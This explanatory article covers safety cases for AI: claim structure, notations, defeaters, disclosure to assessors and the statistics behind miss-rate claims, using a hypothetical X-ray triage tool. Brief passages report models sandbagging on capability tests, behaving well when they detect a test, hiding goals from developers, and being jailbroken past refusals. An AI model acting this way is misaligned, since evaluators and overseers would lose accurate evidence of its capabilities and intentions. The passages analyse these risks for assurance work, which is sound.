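# Safety cases for AI systems: claims, evidence and outside attestation that protects trade secrets

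## What a safety case is and why a client needs one

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power, aviation, railways and offshore oil, and makers of self-driving cars and hospital software now write them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to put a system into use. Someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker, perhaps a company board or a regulator, then acts on it. Readers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

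Safety cases began in British nuclear licensing. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires every plant to have a licence, and one of the standard licence conditions requires an adequate safety case, according to Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002). Offshore oil followed after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Under regulations made in 1992, it became illegal, after a transition period, to run any installation in British waters without a safety case that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, had accepted.

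Much of the benefit of a safety case seems to come from writing it. Wilkinson, an Australian offshore safety official, describes an operator that noticed, while preparing its case, long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. In HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), nine of 21 companies told outside researchers that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others credited the public inquiry that had recommended the regulations. These are managers' opinions, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. Critics say that a bad case gives false comfort, and the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 made that criticism hard to dismiss.

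### Claims, evidence and arguments

Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that reads chest X-rays and flags the urgent ones for a radiologist to look at first. The company will not reveal the scans it trained the model on or the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine its output. The company claims to one hospital that version 3.1 misses at most 2% of urgent scans from that hospital's scanners.

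A claim is a statement about a system that can be true or false. A usable claim specifies the property, the version, the conditions of use and the threshold. The company's claim specifies all four, whereas "works well on chest X-rays" gives only a vague property. The definition in ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025), a technical specification for hospitals and their suppliers, also allows for limits on how uncertain the figure may be and how long the claim holds. The company has given neither, so before looking at any evidence, the hospital should ask how sure the company is of the 2% and whether the figure would still hold if the scanner or the patients changed.

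Evidence is whatever the company offers to support the claim, such as a test result, an analysis, a record or an observation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists the design, the development process, prior experience, testing and formal analysis as possible sources. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, if sound, makes the claim believable.

The argument is the part people tend to leave out. Say the company ran a test in which the software missed 1.5% of urgent scans. The claim about this hospital follows only if several other things are true:

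- the test scans came from scanners like this hospital's;
- the radiologists who labelled the test scans were right about which ones were urgent;
- none of the test scans had been in the training data;
- the test included enough urgent scans that luck does not explain the good result;
- the company tested the same version that the hospital will install.

Each of these is a smaller claim that needs its own support. The argument continues down until every branch ends in evidence or in an assumption, which is a claim the author makes without support. In a well-made case, the author labels each assumption as one.

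An assurance case has the same structure but can concern any property of a system. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by SCSC, a British club of safety engineers, gives the security case as an example, and a company could also write one about fairness. A safety case is an assurance case whose top claim is that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Strictly, the 2% claim is therefore not yet the top claim of a safety case for the X-ray software. The hospital also needs to know how many harmless scans the software flags, since those push urgent ones down the queue, and whether a radiologist reaches a missed scan within the hour or the following week.

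Even so, the company's claim is far easier to argue than the ones that concern developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Buhl and colleagues sketch a top claim that such a system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. No test set can directly measure such a small chance. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues concluded that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, or even how to word its top claim.

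### How the two notations draw a case

A long argument is hard to follow in prose, so engineers draw it as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most used graphical notation. It came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The British firm Adelard developed another widely used notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE).

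In GSN, a claim is called a "goal" and sits in a rectangle. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, explains how the lower goals together support the one above. Evidence appears as a "solution", a circle containing only a reference to a document. Arrows with solid heads show support. Arrows with hollow heads attach the context in which a claim applies, the assumptions behind it (an oval marked A) and any justification for choosing it (an oval marked J). A hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument the author has not developed, which helps a reader find gaps. The rules forbid loops, so a goal cannot support itself through a chain of other goals.

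CAE has fewer shapes. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which applies it to an AI system, ovals are claims, parallelograms are arguments and boxes are evidence. Here is a fragment of the X-ray case in both notations:

| Part of the case | GSN | CAE | X-ray software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal (rectangle) | Claim (oval) | Version 3.1 misses at most 2% of urgent scans from this hospital's scanners |
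| Reasoning | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument (parallelogram) | Argue from a test on scans from the same models of scanner |
| Evidence | Solution (circle) | Evidence (box) | Test report for version 3.1 |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Claim without support | The hospital keeps its current scanner settings |

CAE and GSN differ mostly in minor ways. According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), their concepts are similar, but CAE lacks GSN's modules, which are self-contained packages of argument. A hospital that wants to fit a supplier's argument into a larger one of its own might therefore prefer GSN.

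Safety cases also differ in whether they may leave reasoning unstated. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lets the author link evidence directly to a claim when the step will be obvious to the audience, while the debate sketch puts an argument between every claim and whatever supports it. The stricter practice is better for a client, because the step from "1.5% on our test scans" to "at most 2% on yours" looks obvious to the person who ran the test, but it is the step the hospital should question.

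SCSC acknowledges that a GSN diagram records the argument its author asserts but does not establish that the argument is true. A reader who disagrees can still point to the box they dispute.

### Documents that resemble a safety case

A safety case differs from the other documents that suppliers provide. A test report gives results, which would be one piece of evidence in a safety case. A system card, which an AI company publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards, covers more, but it can report many results without committing the company to any conclusion about a particular use. Buhl and colleagues say that a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices that the developer followed is not a safety case, because it doesn't explain why the outcome is safe enough.

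Certificates are more reassuring because they come from outside the company, but sometimes they reassure people more than they should. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from what was then the international forum of accreditation bodies, formally defines certification as a third-party attestation about a product, process, system or person. The best-known certificates cover management systems, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. The X-ray company could meet both standards and hold both certificates while selling software that misses one urgent scan in ten, because these certificates cover how the company is managed rather than how accurate its software is.

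"Attestation" is the broader term. In the international vocabulary reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, it means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. Under that definition, a company can attest to its own product, which the vocabulary calls a declaration, but this gives the hospital only the seller's word again. An attestation can add to that only if it is a signed statement by someone other than the developer that certain evidence exists and shows what the developer claims. Such an attestation can cover a whole safety case or a single test report, and its value depends on what the signer examined.

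### Three parties and a disclosure problem

Wilkinson argues that the operator of an installation should write the safety case because it will always know the installation better than any regulator. A competent, independent regulator with the power to stop the work then has to challenge the case. Inspectors also have to visit the site, because what they find there often differs from the document. Some operators submitted poor cases for well-run installations, and others submitted flattering cases for poor ones.

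The X-ray sale has the same imbalance of knowledge but worse incentives. An oil company that argues badly about its own platform may lose the platform and its crew. A software company can still make the sale with a bad argument, and although it may later face damage to its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, a missed collapsed lung harms a patient in the client's hospital. The sale therefore involves three parties: a developer that knows most and wants to sell, a client that bears the harm, and an assessor, the outsider who checks the evidence for the client. The client can rely on the assessor only if the assessor sees enough of the evidence.

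England's health service already requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to give the hospital its clinical safety case report, under a standard called DCB0129 (Shahidipour, 2026, *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*). The report covers the risks the manufacturer identified, the controls it built in and the controls it is leaving to the hospital. The hospital then assesses its own set-up under a companion standard. A medical device maker can keep private the fuller risk file required by the international standard ISO 14971, but it must disclose any remaining risks in the manual or on the label.

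Whether the X-ray software falls under DCB0129 depends on how the hospital installs it. The standard covers medical software that is part of a health IT system, but not standalone medical software or software inside an X-ray machine. It also predates the current wave of AI. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions of both standards appeared in 2018, and all 11 focus groups that met in 2025 identified critical gaps, including AI governance.

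A report on risks and controls is in any case a long way from the material an assessor of AI might want. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) mentions training data, the models themselves and information about how the firm governs them, and it records complaints from assurance firms that they cannot get enough of it. Developers commonly hold back four things:

- They withhold weights because anyone who copies them has the product without the cost of training it, and because an attacker who has them can search at leisure for inputs that fool the model.
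- They withhold training data because it may contain patients' records or material under contract, and because a good collection of labelled scans may be their main advantage over rivals.
- They withhold methods, such as how they cleaned the data or chose the score at which a scan counts as urgent, because competitors could copy them.
- They withhold test sets because a model can train on scans whose answers have leaked, by accident or on purpose, and its later scores then mean little.

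The UK government adds that firms may also withhold information because they put delivery first, do not appreciate the risks their systems pose, or fear giving away too much when nobody has told them what an assessor needs. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, found that suppliers can be reluctant to share even performance metrics. That is much harder to defend than keeping patients' records private and test answers secret, which serves the client as well as the seller. If a company claims a 2% miss rate but will not show how it measured the rate, the hospital cannot assess the claim.

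One compromise is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests a summary of the case for the people the system makes decisions about (here, the patients) and a more detailed version for experts, assessors and auditors. A vendor can offer prospective customers a portfolio of claims backed by evidence, and keep commercially sensitive or private evidence in a repository that only a smaller group of overseers, assessors and auditors can access.

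The hospital could check some things about the X-ray software without such an arrangement. It knows its own scanners, and if the company lets it run version 3.1 on old scans with known outcomes, it can count the misses without seeing the model's weights. But it cannot find out whether the company's test scans were also in the training data, or how many tests the company ran before reporting the best one. An assessor with the training data and the full test records could answer both questions. The hospital would still need a way to know that the assessor had received the real training data and all the records, and that both belonged to version 3.1.

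## How an argument leads from evidence to a claim

An assessor cannot check the claim that "the model is safe", however much they can see. A developer can reach a testable claim by starting with the ways the system could do harm. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does this for a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires and send alerts to the ground. The emergency services might miss a fire, so the alert service must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area, place each one within 200 metres of its true position and report it within three hours of its start. The emergency services might also respond to a fire that does not exist, so the service must raise no more false alerts than the current one, which averages 52 a month. Without the limit on false alerts, a detector that reported fires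 everywhere would meet the requirements.

Someone still has to justify the figures set in the requirements. It is easy to test whether a system meets a 95% requirement, but the test can't show whether 95% is enough for the fire service, which may need 99%.

When nobody can measure the risk directly, Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing the system with something familiar, as when a carmaker argues that its self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. A developer can also use a proxy, such as a limit on what the model can do. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) draft a case about hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They deliberately leave their top claim as "no unacceptable cyber risk" because they think a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than anyone can yet deliver. That is honest, but somebody else then has to decide what is unacceptable, and the claims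 lower down have to be much more specific. One of these is that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a particular set of tasks.

Statements about test results need the same care. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) work through a reliability case that rests on the statement "Passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count. They replace the statement with one that the system met N successive demands without a failure and had no other failures. The X-ray company's 1.5% has the same weakness as "Passed N tests" if the company ran the test five times with different settings and reported only the best run.

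### Breaking up the X-ray claim

The table splits the X-ray company's 2% claim into four subclaims and gives one defeater for each. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Test data: the test scans are new to the model and have correct labels | Records of where each scan came from; labels from two radiologists working separately | Some patients have one scan in the training data and another in the test |
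| Scanner types: the test result holds for every model of scanner the hospital uses | Miss rate for each model of scanner | The test included very few scans from portable machines |
| Staff use: staff run every chest scan through the software at the urgency setting the company tested | Logs from a month's trial at the hospital | Night staff change the setting to get fewer false alarms |
| Updates: the software and the images it receives stay as they were in the test | Version records from the hospital's IT department | The scanner manufacturer changes how its machines process images |

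The scanner defeater could invalidate the claim even if no one lied. Suppose the test had 1,000 urgent scans and the software missed 15, which gives the 1.5%. Suppose only 60 of those scans came from portable machines, and the software missed six of them. Its miss rate is then 10% on portable machines and just under 1% on the rest. If a fifth of this hospital's urgent scans come from portable machines, it should expect the software to miss about 2.8% of its urgent scans. The company can answer this defeater by testing more portable scans or by narrowing its claim to exclude them.

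How staff use the software is harder to check from outside the hospital, because people often depart from the written procedure for good reasons. Habli and colleagues describe a study of how intensive care nurses give drugs by drip. The procedure requires a written prescription first, but in an emergency a doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug before the prescription is written. Software that required the prescription first would hinder staff in an emergency. Logs from a trial are therefore better evidence of how staff use the X-ray software than the user manual is.

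The main claim could be false even if all four subclaims are true. For example, the hospital's archive might compress images before the software receives them, or the hospital might treat many children when the test included none. So the case also needs a claim that the subclaims cover everything that matters, which is usually the hardest claim to support and the one most easily left out.

### Warrants, deduction and induction

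In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the term "warrant" for the general rule that connects evidence to a claim, which people often leave unstated. In his example, the evidence is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the claim is that he is presumably a British subject. The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The nationality laws back this warrant, but it has exceptions, for instance if both of Harry's parents were foreigners.

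In the X-ray case, the evidence is a miss rate of 1.5% on the test, and the claim is a miss rate of at most 2% at this hospital. The warrant is that the software has about the same miss rate at hospitals with the same scanners. Results from hospitals that already use the software could back the warrant, and an unusual mix of patients would be an exception to it. A hospital may learn more by asking for the warrant than by asking for another test, because the company may never have written the warrant down.

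A step from subclaims to a claim can be deductive or inductive. In a deductive step, the claim must be true if the subclaims are. In an inductive step, the subclaims make the claim likely but do not guarantee it. For example, "The software worked on all four scanner models we tested, so it will work on your hospital's scanner" is inductive. It becomes deductive if we add the premise that the hospital's scanner is one of those four models and behaves like the one tested.

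Bloomfield and Rushby want reasoning to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Adding a premise moves uncertainty out of the reasoning and into a statement that someone can question. The uncertainty remains, but a client can more easily decide what to challenge. When a team cannot yet fill a gap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a dummy premise stating that something is missing, which stays in the diagram until somebody replaces it.

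*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI needs a wider mix of reasoning. Alongside deduction and induction, it accepts statistical reasoning, analogy with an earlier system, and abduction, which means inferring the most plausible cause of a failure and checking that a fix removes it. This fairly describes how people assess AI, but some of the paper's examples show why the stricter approach is attractive. In one, a system for evaluating documents passes its checks on policy, testing, access control and monitoring, and the paper concludes by deduction that the system is safe. That deduction needs the premise that any system that passes those four checks is safe, which the example does not include. In another, a new language model is judged acceptable because it does as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks, which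 assumes that ChatGPT and Gemini were acceptable.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield (Adelard and City, University of London) and John Rushby (SRI International) designed Assurance 2.0 partly to counter confirmation bias. People who write a safety case want the system to pass, so they notice whatever supports it. Outside reviewers help, but they tend to arrive late. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore make the search for defeaters part of writing the case, just as engineers already search for hazards while designing a system.

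They distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence does not establish the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, a test may have included too few portable scans. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as another hospital's records showing that version 3.1 missed 5% of urgent scans. The company can often answer an undercutting defeater with more evidence, but a rebutting defeater may force it to change the software or withdraw the claim.

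Good evidence also has to distinguish the claim from its opposite. One measure of this that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss uses two probabilities: *p*, the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *q*, the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is their difference divided by their sum:

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

Suppose a good test result has a 90% chance of appearing if the X-ray claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false (both figures are invented). The measure is then (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.5. If the company had picked only easy scans, the result might have a 95% chance of appearing either way. The measure would then be zero, and the same good result would not support the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend calculating this in most cases. They think that judging it informally, as "low" or "high", is already enough to identify a lot of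 weak evidence.

A second team can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. One strong defeater is enough for the countercase to succeed, because the original case has to withstand all of them. A hospital could ask an assessor to write one for the X-ray software without asking for a complete safety case.

In Assurance 2.0, a belief counts as justified once the team has dealt with every doubt it has identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some smaller doubts will remain, and the team records those it decided to accept. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes these as defeaters that somebody must accept before the case is complete. For the X-ray software, the team might record that nobody has tested scans of children under five and that the hospital will not use the software on them, which is more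 useful to the hospital than a general assurance of quality.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply the method to general-purpose models. If investigators find that a defeater holds, they mark the affected part of the argument as unsupported, which warns anyone relying on the claims above it. Some remaining doubts come from circumstances outside the developer's control, and the developer can manage these partly by monitoring the model in use.

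There is little evidence that Assurance 2.0 leads to safer systems. Bloomfield and Rushby report "some success" in training engineers and managers and mention research projects with regulators and industry, but they don't compare the method with cases written in the ordinary way. The method also depends on people thinking of the right defeaters. If nobody working on the case knows that the archive compresses images, the record of remaining doubts will not include it.

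### Types of claim, argument and evidence

A developer writing a first case may not know what kinds of claim are open to it. Lee and colleagues, most of them at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies and in January 2026 published a set of types to choose from. They group claims into three families, which here describe the X-ray software:

| Type of claim | What it asserts | X-ray example |
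|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based | The system is safe outright, or at least as safe as something else | Version 3.1 misses no more urgent scans than version 3.0 |
| Constrained | The system is safe within stated limits | Version 3.1 misses at most 2% of urgent scans from adults on fixed scanners |
| Capability-limited | The system cannot do the harmful thing | The software can reorder the queue but cannot delete a scan or issue a report |

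The capability-limited claim is attractive because an engineer can check it by inspecting how the software connects to the hospital's systems. But it covers only one kind of harm, since software that cannot delete a scan can still put it at the bottom of the queue.

A developer can argue that several safeguards together prevent harm, that the system does no worse than a baseline, or that the estimated risk falls below a limit. A developer can also argue that engineers found and removed the cause of an earlier failure, that the system lacks a dangerous ability or cannot use it, or that it follows a recognised standard. For evidence, Lee and colleagues list tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, mathematical proofs, records from real use, and studies of a model's internal workings.

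Lee and colleagues intend the types to overlap. An argument from a standard, for example, appears under two headings. The list is therefore more useful for noticing missing evidence than for sorting it. If every piece of evidence for the X-ray software is a benchmark score, the company might ask why it has no records from real use.

Their review also found two common faults in the studies. Many studies claim that a system is "no worse than" another without saying whether anyone had shown the other to be safe. Many also present test results without saying how independent or recent the tests were, or which version they covered. The X-ray company could make both mistakes by writing, "Version 3.1 matches the leading product in our tests."

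### York's BIG argument

The BIG argument, by Habli and colleagues at the University of York, joins several smaller arguments that specialists often write separately. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top level is an ethical argument about who gains from the system and who bears its risks. The next level is an argument about the whole system, including the people who use it. The bottom level contains arguments about the AI models inside the system, with one form for a single-purpose model and another for a general-purpose model.

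The ethical level can change what counts as a good X-ray result. Hospitals use portable scanners mostly for patients who are too ill to move. If the software does worst on those scans, the sickest patients carry most of the risk even when the average miss rate is acceptable. One claim in the York argument is that no group should bear risk without any benefit, and a single miss rate for the whole hospital cannot support that claim.

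The system level covers what happens when the model is wrong. A second check might catch the mistake, or the hospital might limit how long an unflagged scan can wait. With such measures, the argument can make a weaker claim about the model. At the model level, the argument covers safety requirements, the choice of training data, training, testing and use in the hospital, in that order. Each stage has to connect to a harm identified at a higher level.

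The York team's clearest example is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change of dose can harm the patient. Habli and colleagues report that the first version recommended a large change between consecutive doses in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The team gave the model information about the size of the change and added a penalty to its training, which was zero for small changes and grew once a change passed 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8% of cases.

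The links in this safety case connect a doctor's concern about sudden dose changes to the specific line of training code it led to, and the team could measure the effect of that line. But the 8% rate of sudden changes is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and because the comparison used past cases, it cannot show whether patients would have done better. Someone at the ethical and system levels still has to decide whether 8% is acceptable and what a nurse should do when the system recommends a large change.

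This kind of argument is harder to make for general-purpose models. If the X-ray company had built its software on another firm's general model, it would also need an argument about that model, and the other firm might not disclose how the model was trained or when it will change. In *What's Your Context* (2025), Feakins, Habli and Morgan acknowledge that such models can be too complex for established methods, which rely on a well-defined context. Habli and colleagues also call for more case studies of real AI systems. Their own examples illustrate parts of the argument in different industries, and none covers the whole argument for a single product.

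### The cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), wrote one of the most detailed draft safety cases for frontier AI. They argue that the model poses no unacceptable risk because it could not do serious harm even without safeguards, which is known as an inability argument. They present the draft as a proof of concept, not as a case for any real model.

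1. They divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can list the novel ones in advance, so for these the developer relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. One defeater is that an attack may do its damage before anyone notices. Another is that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its own product.

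2. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each of which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a person with no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer should test at least the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list may be incomplete.

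3. The developer cannot let a model loose on a power station, so it picks proxy tasks. These are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. The pass mark comes from people: the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on.

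4. The developer chooses the test setting. It can have volunteers attempt the tasks with the model's help, which shows directly how much a beginner gains, but this is expensive and volunteers may be less determined than criminals. It can also let the model work on its own with software tools, because a skilled attacker might build an agent around it that does better than the model does in conversation.

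5. The developer reports the result and argues that the testers got the best performance they could out of the model, using better prompts, tools and extra training. Somebody may find a better technique after release. A hostile state may have private data on software weaknesses to train the model with. The model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely in the models of 2024.

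Setting out the steps this way lets readers disagree with a particular one. The second step seems especially open to question because it assumes that attacks which are hard for people are also hard for models. A model may do badly at something a beginner finds easy and do well at something that takes an expert weeks. The fifth step has a different weakness: a model's failure at a task shows only that these testers, with these tools, did not get it to succeed, and the developer still has to argue that nobody else will.

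This debate is now mostly irrelevant to the leading models, which by late 2026 are good enough at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that their developers cannot credibly claim inability. The template's main premise no longer holds for these models, but the template still suits weaker ones, and much of its work on risk models and test settings is reusable.

### Arguing from safeguards and behaviour

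In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected that early safety cases could argue simply that the model is unable to cause harm (inability). They expected developers of more capable models to have to argue that safeguards prevent harm (control), that the model could cause harm but reliably does not (trustworthiness), or that other trusted AI systems have judged the model safe (deference).

These arguments need more support than the one they replace. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a developer that argues from control has to show that restrictions stop the model from using its dangerous abilities, that nobody will modify the model to get around them, and that nobody will steal its weights. If a model couldn't help an attacker, stealing it would gain the attacker little. If the model can help, the safety case depends on the company's computer security, and a client who wants to check that security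 has to ask about one of the most closely guarded parts of the business.

Safeguards must also withstand people who are trying to break them. Habli and colleagues cite a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, run jointly by the British and American AI safety institutes. The testers got the model to help with potentially harmful requests by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The model is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current safeguards, but it does show that evidence of refusals on ordinary requests cannot support a claim about determined attackers. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer should track how often a safeguard works after release and revise the safety case when someone finds a new jailbreak.

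Arguments from a model's behaviour have a further difficulty, because a model may behave well when it detects a test. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers may need evidence about the model's internal workings, which developers did not understand well enough in 2024. *How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) rates the arguments a developer might use on how soon the developer could make them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems. Monitoring was among the three that did best overall, but no argument got full marks on all three measures. These ratings are the judgement of four researchers, but they suggest that no single argument was ready to replace the argument from inability.

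### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that frontier AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. The draft safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues say that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want developers to identify hazards before training, keep a log of them, choose training data and methods with those hazards in mind, and record who accepted any remaining risk.

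AI researchers justify safety cases partly by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power. If researchers drop the methods those industries use, they cannot rely on those industries' record with safety cases. That record also has little empirical evidence behind it.

Feakins and colleagues object that the cyber template attaches evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. Adelard's guidance allows this when the step is obvious, so it isn't a notation error. But it is far from obvious that a monitoring plan shows a model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks, so an argument would have helped here. The criticism that the drafts neglect the later stages of a system's life is only partly fair to Goemans and colleagues, who include monitoring, revision and an emergency plan, but it seems right about the field as a whole. At most a tenth of the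 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed connected claims to monitoring and to decisions about what to do with the results.

AI researchers give reasons for departing from older practice. Goemans and colleagues say that the existing literature offers a foundation but does not necessarily transfer to frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues say that many standard ways of assessing risk are hard to apply because nobody understands in detail how these models work and people use them for almost anything. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover a model's abilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and that when a company uses another firm's model, the model may change without warning.

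These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can list a frontier model's hazards in advance. They do not justify failing to record what the developer filtered out of the training data, or why it chose one training method over another. The developer makes those decisions itself, and an assessor could check the records later. The reasons apply even less to the X-ray software, which has one task and a known set of users, so its developer has little excuse for not following established practice.

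Feakins and colleagues offer their own draft, which covers two hazards: a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that appears to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones. For each, they argue from measures taken during development, at release and afterwards. In a separate example, they note that a developer cannot remove all weapons information from its training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because refusals are imperfect, the developer adds further training and names someone to accept the side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more. This structure is more complete than the cyber template's. However, the evidence in their draft comes from published research, not from tests of a particular model, so the draft is no closer to establishing that any model is safe.

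A reader can still find gaps in an argument from drafts like these. In the cyber template, Goemans and colleagues assume without evidence that they have identified every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and every important reason why testers might underestimate a model. Anyone can see those gaps in the diagram, without access to a model or confidential information. A reader of the X-ray draft can likewise see the problem with portable scanners before anybody runs a test. To find out whether the software misses 1% of those scans or 10%, the hospital needs the scans, the results and some way of judging how far to trust them.

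## Calculating how far a claim can be trusted

### How many scans a claim needs

Suppose the X-ray software's true miss rate is 2%. It then has a 98% chance of catching any one urgent scan, about a 96% chance (0.98 × 0.98) of catching two in a row, and just under a 5% chance of catching 149 in a row. So if the company tests version 3.1 on 149 urgent scans and it misses none, either the miss rate is below 2% or the company got a result that had less than a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Statisticians say this result supports "at most 2%" at 95% confidence.

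The same reasoning works for any rate. If the miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* scans is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. For a confidence level *C*, the company needs enough scans to bring that chance down to 1 − *C*:

$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For 2% at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 148.3, so the company needs 149 scans. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the rate gives roughly the same number. Only urgent scans count, so if one scan in 20 is urgent, the company has to collect about 60,000 scans to test the 0.1% claim.

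Most real tests include some misses. The company then has to find the miss rate at which it would have only a 5% chance of seeing *k* misses or fewer, where *k* is the number it saw:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

Three misses in 400 urgent scans is an observed rate of 0.75%, and the formula gives an upper bound of about 1.9%, just low enough to support the claim. The company's own test had 15 misses in 1,000, an observed rate of 1.5%, but its upper bound of 2.3% is too high to support the claim. Software with a true miss rate of 2% would do that well or better about 15% of the time. A test of 1,000 urgent scans would support the claim only with 12 misses or fewer.

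Small groups of scans need their own calculation. The test included only 60 urgent scans from portable machines. Even if the software had caught all 60, the company could claim only that it misses at most 4.9% of urgent scans from those machines.

People often compare the observed figure with the limit without calculating an upper bound. Lee and colleagues illustrate statistical reasoning with a system that counts as acceptable because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the limit of 0.25. If the score were a failure rate from nine failures in 50 trials, the upper bound would be about 0.29, which is over the limit.

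### Assumptions behind the formula

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a safety system that handles about 4,600 test demands without failing. This supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, but only if each test case is as likely to come up in the test as in real use, and if whoever checks the results recognises every failure. In the X-ray test, if the radiologist who labelled a scan overlooked a collapsed lung and the software overlooks it too, the miss isn't counted.

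A good result at one site may not carry over to another. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini point out that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. The hospital therefore has good reason to run the software on its own old scans, even if the company has already tested it on thousands of others.

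The scans also have to be independent. Suppose the 149 scans came from only 50 patients, and the software either caught all of a patient's scans or missed them all. The company would have only 50 independent results, which support "at most 5.8%".

The software version must also stay the same. Suppose the software gets the hundredth scan wrong, the company fixes the fault, and the next 149 scans go well. The company can count those 149 but not the 99 before the fix, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini say the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the software for a long time without seeing a failure.

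Finally, the company has to report every attempt. Software with a 2% miss rate has about a 5% chance of passing the 149-scan test. If the company runs the test five times on fresh scans and reports only the best run, that chance rises to about 22%.

### Why testing cannot support very low failure rates

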